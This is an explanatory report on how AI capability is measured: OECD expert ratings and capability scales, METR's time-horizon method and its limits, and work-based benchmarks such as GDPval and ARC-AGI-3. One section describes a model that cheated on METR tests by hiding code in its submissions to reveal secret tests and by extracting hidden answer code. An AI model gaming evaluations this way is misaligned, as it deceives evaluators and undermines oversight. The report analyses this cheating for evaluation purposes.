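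The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes two rounds of expert ratings. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could answer each question. In 2021, another panel of 11, including six from the first, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online and then met for four hours. They used a scale from 0% (sure that AI could not answer the question) to 100% (sure that it could). They had to imagine a research team with a year and up to $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. The panel needed a rule like this because nobody had built a system for these questions, but it meant that they were also estimating how an engineering project would turn out.

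The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite answer thought AI could solve it. These were the results for literacy:

| Difficulty of question | AI, 2016 | AI, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 or below | – | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 or above | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| All questions | 55% | 80% | about 51% |

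(The average adult's overall score is calculated from the other rows.) The 70% for the hardest questions is only seven out of ten, leaving out two questions on which the experts split evenly. The overall rise is more reliable, and it fits the fact that language models trained on very large amounts of text began to arrive in 2018. The OECD concluded that AI could read about as well as adults at Level 3, and only 10% of adults in the countries tested read better than that.

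The panel agreed much less about numeracy. Four experts were pessimistic and four were optimistic, so the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning and gave them fuller instructions. The specialists finished in September 2022 and also disagreed. Of the 15 experts, five thought on average that AI could answer at most about 20% of the questions, and four thought it could answer at least 80%. By majority vote, AI could answer about two-thirds of the test. But two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions.

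Much of this disagreement was about what the experts were supposed to judge. One question required turning a salesperson's mileage log into a claim for travel expenses. Some experts rated AI highly because they thought a system could learn to do this from enough similar tables. Others gave a lower rating because they thought a single system had to handle every question in the test. The four specialists gave very different ratings even though they agreed fairly well about the technology, and even the most pessimistic of them expected AI to be able to do the test within a year. They all understood that they were rating one system, but differed over whether to count the progress AI would make during the hypothetical year of development.

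A majority vote can hide a split like this. Suppose that six of 11 experts think AI can answer every question and five think it can answer none. AI scores 100%, although the average of their ratings is 55%. If one of the six changes their mind, AI scores zero. The discussion was meant to bring the experts closer to agreement, but none of the original 11 revised a rating after it.

The test itself also had a weakness, because tests for people leave out abilities that almost everyone has. One numeracy question asks how many bottles are in a picture of packaged bottles. The arithmetic is trivial for a computer, but the packaging hides many of the bottles. The first panel gave AI its lowest rating on this question because of the vision it required.

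After the 2016 round, the OECD estimated that 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above that of computers. After 2021, it estimated that 59% of workers used literacy every day at a level no higher than AI's. Both estimates assume that a person and a machine with similar test results would also read about equally well at work, which is doubtful where the job requires knowledge of the customers or the firm.

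In 2021 the experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026. They were probably right about most of the reading and arithmetic, but AI might still miscount the bottles, since models tested on counting in 2026 did far worse than people. By 2023 researchers could test a chatbot directly instead of asking experts. That year the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project published a comparison of GPT with 15-year-old students on its PISA school tests.

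### Nine abilities and five levels

The same project published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work. They cover nine abilities, each with a scale of five described levels. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical report behind them and another 25 reviewed it. Five of the people who wrote the scales had also been on the 2021 panel.

The OECD chose to measure abilities instead of work tasks because an economy has thousands of tasks, and most of them require several abilities at once. It also wanted scales that would last. Human abilities change very little, so the top of a scale can stay fixed while AI improves.

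Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can do everything that people can do with the ability in question. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of what the level describes. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Main obstacles to a higher level |
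|---|---:|---|
| Language | 3 | Faulty reasoning, false statements, no continuous learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Poor at perceiving what other people intend |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems described in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Cannot assess its own work or adapt it to a changing context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor at judging its own knowledge or using unfamiliar information |
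| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Does not learn from experience as it goes along |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the look of objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Clutter, and objects that vary in shape, size and weight |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, and working with people |

No single system had all these abilities. The rating for creativity relied on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, while the OECD considered language models typical of level 2. The rating for problem solving relied on planning programs, because they are better than people at narrow jobs such as logistics. A firm that buys one chatbot or one robot will therefore get much less capability than the table suggests.

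### The language and vision scales

Each level comes with typical tasks. These are some of them for four of the scales:

| Level | Language | Vision | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keyword search | Scanning barcodes | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions | Vacuuming floors |
| 2 | Working out a sentence's grammar | Detecting faces | Putting toy blocks in a container | Picking fruit |
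| 3 | Scoring essays | Guiding a driverless car | Setting a table | Moving supplies and cleaning in a hospital |
| 4 | Holding a dialogue | Supporting a robot that does many kitchen jobs | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever is available |
| 5 | Describing videos | Following complex scenes as they change | Helping someone dress | Helping a disabled person at home |

The language scale combines six things: command of meaning, forms of input and output (such as text and speech), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A level 1 system uses human-written rules to match keywords in a single language. A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences and can do some basic analysis, but only in widely used languages. Apple's assistant Siri is at the low end of level 2.

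A level 3 system reliably understands and expresses meaning, draws on several bodies of knowledge, and shows some logical and social reasoning. Developers can improve it with further training. A level 4 system interprets what someone says in context, handles every form of communication, works in languages with little written material, and keeps learning. A level 5 system also understands style, tone and humour, thinks critically, and picks up new languages from small amounts of data.

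The experts placed language models such as GPT-4o on the border between levels 2 and 3. They had the knowledge, range of languages and ability to improve through further training that level 3 requires. But their reasoning was unsound, they could not learn as they went along, and they tended to state false information as fact (known as hallucination). The OECD rated them level 3 because they did most of what that level describes.

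That decision followed the rule, but the description of level 3 includes the word "reliably", and a system that invents facts is not very reliable. The typical tasks also fit the rating badly. Dialogue, which ChatGPT is best known for, is listed at level 4. This presumably refers to dialogue with a full grasp of context, but someone who read only the examples would place ChatGPT a level higher.

The levels of the vision scale differ mainly in how much variation a system can handle. A level 1 system does one job almost perfectly under fixed conditions, as the factory systems of 1982 did. At level 2, it tolerates some changes in lighting and camera position. At level 3, it can do more than one job and use several kinds of image, and it may match people in some areas. A level 4 system copes with large changes, tells very similar objects apart and improves with feedback. At level 5, it handles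 anything a person could, including unfamiliar objects and scenes.

The evidence for vision was unusually systematic. The three researchers who wrote the scale chose 120 fairly dependable applications from a database of more than 600. The OECD reports that half of them were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The researchers also rated 32 component skills, such as detecting motion, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Using an AI system to help rate AI was a strange choice, but the results agreed with those from the applications. Vision's rating of 3 is higher than the level of a typical application because it is the highest level at which systems worked robustly.

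### The manipulation and robotics scales

Manipulation means handling objects. A level 1 robot picks up rigid, simple shapes from known positions and puts them down. At level 2 the objects can lie anywhere within a certain area, and some can be slightly soft. At level 3 the robot picks out the right object from moderate clutter and can handle objects with shiny or slippery surfaces. At level 4 it deals with heavy clutter, partly hidden objects and things with moving parts, but more slowly than a person. A level 5 robot is as quick, precise and adaptable as a skilled person in any surroundings.

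Elena Messina, who wrote this scale, found 11 suitable benchmarks, none of which covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. The OECD's example of level 2 is the robot arms used in manufacturing. Amazon's Vulcan robot, announced six months after the ratings were settled, takes goods out of crowded compartments, which seems closer to level 3. But it can't handle every type of item, so whether it reaches that level depends on how strictly one reads "reliable".

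The scale for robotic intelligence rates a robot's ability to act independently, which combines perception, movement, planning and dealing with people. At level 1, a robot repeats a simple job in surroundings that never change. At level 2, the job is still fixed in advance, but the surroundings can vary a little. At level 3, a robot works through several loosely defined steps and cooperates with people. At level 4, it does various long tasks in changing conditions and understands its own limits. At level 5, a robot can turn a vague request into a plan, use common sense and refuse to do something illegal or unethical.

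The OECD named delivery robots and industrial automation as the most advanced systems and put them at level 2. It did not mention Waymo's driverless taxis, which were already in service. The typical tasks of level 5 include high-performance driving in varied and changing conditions. Waymo's cars do only one job, in places the company has chosen, so they clearly do not meet the whole description of level 5. But they can handle cyclists and busy junctions, so they have little in common with a fruit-picking robot, and the scale has no obvious place for a system that does one very hard thing well.

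### What a level can and cannot measure

The levels are not evenly spaced. In 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy was already picking up wooden toy parts and setting them out on a table, which is close to the typical level 2 task for manipulation. Freddy was slow and sometimes failed, but it had got some way towards a level that the field had still not left half a century later. A rating of 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability, and an average of the nine ratings would mean very little. (A time horizon at least has a unit, since it is measured in minutes or hours of human work.)

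The OECD acknowledges that the design of the scales partly explains why all nine ratings are 2 or 3. The experts put steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and steps still to come at the top. If they had divided the remaining steps more finely, the same systems would have looked further from the top.

The OECD's rule for assigning a level is also not entirely consistent. Its overview requires "most aspects" of a level, but its account of the method says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that point. Suppose a system is at level 4 on two of the six parts of the language scale, level 3 on two and level 2 on the other two. The first version puts it at level 3, because it reaches at least that level on four of the six parts. The second version puts it at level 2, the highest level it reaches on all six.

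The nine scales are not easy to compare with one another. For example, different groups of experts placed the solution to hallucination at different levels. The knowledge scale puts it at level 5, while the metacognition scale requires AI to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to make these levels consistent.

It is hard to tell how far the experts agreed. For the adult skills test, the OECD published each expert's ratings of AI, while its overview of the indicators gives one number per ability and no individual ratings. Some scales had many authors, but one person wrote the manipulation scale and another wrote the knowledge scale. Even if all 25 reviewers had checked individual scales, there would have been fewer than three per scale on average, and some reviewed the whole framework instead. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree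 with its ratings. Its chapters also differ slightly on metacognition. The overview puts the most advanced language models at level 2, and the OECD's fuller account puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3".

The human standard used for comparison also differs between scales, and sometimes within one. For creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, whose typical tasks include writing an international bestseller, which most people could not do. Level 5 for social interaction requires unlimited memory of past encounters, which nobody has. "Full human equivalence" can therefore mean matching an ordinary person, a skilled one, or someone better than any real person. The OECD plans to make its baselines more consistent.

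The ratings were also seven months old when they were published. The experts had considered an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and found it too unreliable to raise the score for problem solving. They left later reasoning models and the AI agents of 2025 for another edition.

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. Early that year, its team posted a request on a European Commission website, *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, in which it still described the indicators as a beta version and made updating them a priority for the year. The project's page lists publications up to May 2026 but shows no revised ratings. The published levels are therefore nearly two years old and describe capabilities as of late 2024.

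### Matching the scales to occupations

The OECD (2026) used the scales to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI. It compared the level of each ability that an occupation requires with the level AI has reached, and combined the differences in an "AI Capability Gap" index. A smaller gap means AI is closer to what the job needs. Ayres and Miller had relied on firms' own estimates for this step in 1981.

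Office and administrative jobs had the smallest total gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Production work, food preparation and serving, and sales came next. The gap was larger for jobs that rely on judgement, dealing with people or varied physical work.

Food preparation ranks high even though robots are only at level 2 in handling objects. This can happen because a job with a large gap in one ability may have a smaller total gap than a job with gaps in several. Take a simplified example with invented job requirements. AI's published ratings are 3 in language and 2 in social interaction, problem solving and manipulation. Suppose a cook needs level 2 in the first three abilities and level 4 in manipulation. The only gap is 2 levels, in manipulation. A manager needs level 4 in language and social interaction, level 3 in problem solving and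 level 1 in manipulation. The gaps are 1, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 4.

The cook is more exposed than the manager by this total, even though a robot that can't handle the food can't do the cook's job at all. A sum can hide one gap that matters more than all the others, and it counts every step between levels as equal.

Looking at each ability separately avoids some of this problem. The OECD found that language and reasoning systems affect some occupations most, while robots and machine vision affect others. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the example of a data entry clerk and a warehouse worker, who may both be highly exposed, but to different machines, and so would need different retraining.

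The measure is meant to help with planning over the next 5 to 10 years, but like the indicators, it doesn't predict job losses.

### Surveys that assign no levels

Two other large surveys had new editions in 2026, and neither rates AI on a scale like the OECD's. Stanford University's AI Index collects benchmark results every year, along with figures on research, investment, laws and public opinion. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments, reviews published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

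The OECD argues that benchmark scores mean little to people outside the field, and that even researchers can't tell how well the scores predict performance in real work. Both points are fair. Its complaint that the AI Index discusses AI's abilities without any comparison to human ones goes too far, because the AI Index has for years charted benchmark scores against human baselines. But those baselines apply only to particular tests and don't cover the whole range of abilities that people use at work.

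A compilation of results can show uneven performance that a single rating would hide. The 2026 AI Index reports that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, while the best model read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time. The OECD's experts would have to fit both results into one or two ratings. Readers of the AI Index can see both, but have to work out for themselves what they imply for an office or a school.

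A compilation also has any faults of the tests it draws on, and it can't cover abilities that lack good tests. The OECD's experts could still rate those abilities. Their scales also include factory arms and other specialised machines, which mostly fall outside the Safety Report's subject of general-purpose AI.

Compilations are easier to keep up to date, since a new result can be added to the old ones, while changing a level means asking experts to agree again. Bengio's group issued two short updates in late 2025 because it thought a yearly report was too slow to keep up with AI.

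## Measuring AI by the length and value of human tasks, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can measure AI by the time or money that people spend on the same work, instead of assigning levels as the OECD does. Engineers did something similar around 1980, when they timed robots against factory workers. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems.

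### How to calculate a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. A program can check whether each answer is correct. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If METR has no usable human time, it relies on an estimate.
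2. The AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is a smooth S-shape, to the success rates. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the human time, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the point where it crosses 80%.

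The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose that two systems both have a 50% horizon of 4 hours, but one has a *β* of 1 and the other a *β* of 0.5:

| Human time | Success if *β* = 1 | Success if *β* = 0.5 |
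|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The two systems have the same headline figure, but the 80% horizon is 1 hour for the first and only 15 minutes for the second. A firm that wants dependable help with short jobs should therefore prefer the first.

METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limitations by one of its main authors, says that people often misread it. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also does not mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

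The human standard is also lower than it may sound, because METR's testers average about five years of relevant experience but are new to the task. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

### From minutes to hours

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first five rows below come from that January release, and the last is a later result:

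| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

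The January figures for recent models are slightly too high. METR (2026) explained in a March post that the curve-fitting software had made the curves too shallow, so those for the strongest models crossed 50% at longer task lengths than they should have. Correcting the mistake lowered these models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, multiplying by 3.6 each year. Since the start of 2024 it has doubled about every 89 days, or multiplied by about 17 each year. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 109 days, which multiplies the horizon by about 10 each year. From the older release to the newer one, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% for one version of GPT-4. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to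 chance variation between runs, and partly to new testing software. Progress was fast on both sets, but the measured speed depends partly on which tasks METR included.

Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive and the growth during 2025 look more impressive.

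### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates. By METR's calculation, about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's time can put it among the longest. METR thought that allowing for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though it was very unsure of the size of the reduction.

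With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's estimated horizon. METR keeps most of its tasks secret but has published some, including five on machine-learning research. Without the published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic denied training the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR instead attributes the drop to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at tasks that involve optimising something, which is plausible, since the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere.

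The shape of the curve can also lower a model's horizon when its performance improves. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which pushed the point where it crosses 50% further out.

Similar problems arose when horizons were much shorter. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four, yet the curve still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. At the time, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long.

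None of this makes the trend an illusion. The March post tried many reasonable alternatives, and most stayed inside the published ranges. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a sensible reading of the 12-hour figure. In January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She did not take the new estimate literally, but a result that large in February still convinced her that her forecast was much too low. (She works for METR, though she had made the forecast in public before the result came out.)

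### How cheating changes the score

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

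METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for a buyer, who gets no working product when a system only fools the checker. But it may understate ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes measures skill at breaking the test as well as skill at software.

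METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the post. METR wrote that their review had not changed its conclusions.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

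In one of the new tests, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tests are closer to a researcher's work, but they depend more on who does the scoring, since no program can check whether an idea is useful.

METR has also tried measuring AI in money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget below which an AI system achieves more than a person for the same money, and above which the person achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster.

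Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to chance. The expenditure horizon includes the cost of failed ideas and computing, which a time horizon leaves out. But the test covers only one project, and METR estimated the human cost partly from interviews with two contributors and partly from an AI model's guesses.

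### Two tests based on paid work

Other researchers have started from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI picked occupations that have high total wages and involve mostly computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and produced a finished example for each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

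The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs and small computer games. Each system gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
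| Human time | About 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median), 29 hours (average) |
| Typical product | Report, spreadsheet or slides | Video, 3D model, design or game |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators, three per project |
| Human standard | The professional's own version | The freelancer's version |
| To succeed, AI must | Match or beat it | Satisfy a reasonable client at least as well |
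| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

In the autumn of 2025, someone might have thought from the first score alone that AI was close to replacing office workers, or from the second alone that it was useless. Both scores were about paid work and used human work as the standard.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of product. Language models are good at writing reports, but a video or a 3D model requires specialised software and a way to see whether the result looks right. Many of the failed freelance projects had missing parts or unusable files, or were amateurish.

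Length also matters, because a large project gives a system more chances to make a mistake that ruins it. Suppose a project has five parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and the client will reject it if any part is poor. A system with an independent 47.6% chance of succeeding at each part would complete only 2.4% of such projects (0.476^5). The match with the actual score is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how the same system could produce both results.

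GDPval also counts ties in the machine's favour. If a person and a machine were equally good and the judges called a fifth of the comparisons ties, the machine would win or tie 60% of the time. A score of 50% is therefore slightly below parity. The tasks come with full instructions and end after one attempt, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants.

GDPval scores reported by OpenAI rose from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%, or nine of 240 projects, compared with six for Manus. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of what those models can do.

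### One model, two scores

A model's score can also change greatly with its harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and reach it over several levels of increasing difficulty. To set the human baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public who had never seen the games, and people could solve all of the games. In the version released in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best first-time player, so a typical person would not have scored 100%.

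The test rewards efficiency as well as success. A system that completes a level with more actions than the baseline gets this score:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores 25%, because the ratio of the two is squared. Squaring sharply lowers the scores of systems that rely on trial and error, which is one reason the best model scored only about 0.5% at launch.

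In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons between models, which is sensible because every model gets the same software. But 99.9% may better indicate what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. Neither result shows that Astra matches people in general, and the foundation said it was not claiming Astra had reached general intelligence.

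METR's scores also depend on the testing software, though apparently much less. When METR changed the software but kept the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Of the five models METR compared, o3 and GPT-4o succeeded significantly more often with the old software, so the change probably affected them somewhat. For the other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference could have been due to chance.

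### Whether the scores predict performance at work

Critics of METR's chart argue that its tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences, which METR had already acknowledged. A program scores every METR task, nobody has to cooperate, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

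METR agrees with much of this. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it. It also expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons were at different levels. If that pattern holds, the chart is a poor guide to what AI can do in a given job today but a better guide to how fast it is improving.

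Data from inside AI companies now allow a more direct check. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimated success rates for AI agents on its own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing METR's curve through the two October figures, using the middle of each time range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the table, but both horizons are well short of the 12 hours and roughly 70 minutes that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier.

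The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the same comparison in more detail in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

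Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the extrapolations three or four times too high. The extrapolations are also guesses about models METR has not tested, based on scores on a general index of AI ability. Naam has good grounds for saying that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as hours of real work, but his evidence that growth is slower is weaker because it covers only a few months.

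OpenAI's figures also support the other side. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the improvement was not confined to artificial tests. METR also found rapid progress at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But they measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence the critics distrust. Anthropic also removed the most important data from the published report, saying that competitors could use it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

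The disagreement is mainly about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that is hard to check. AI companies can train a model on coding problems by rewarding correct answers automatically, but they have no such signal for whether a research plan is wise. Results can be uneven even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.
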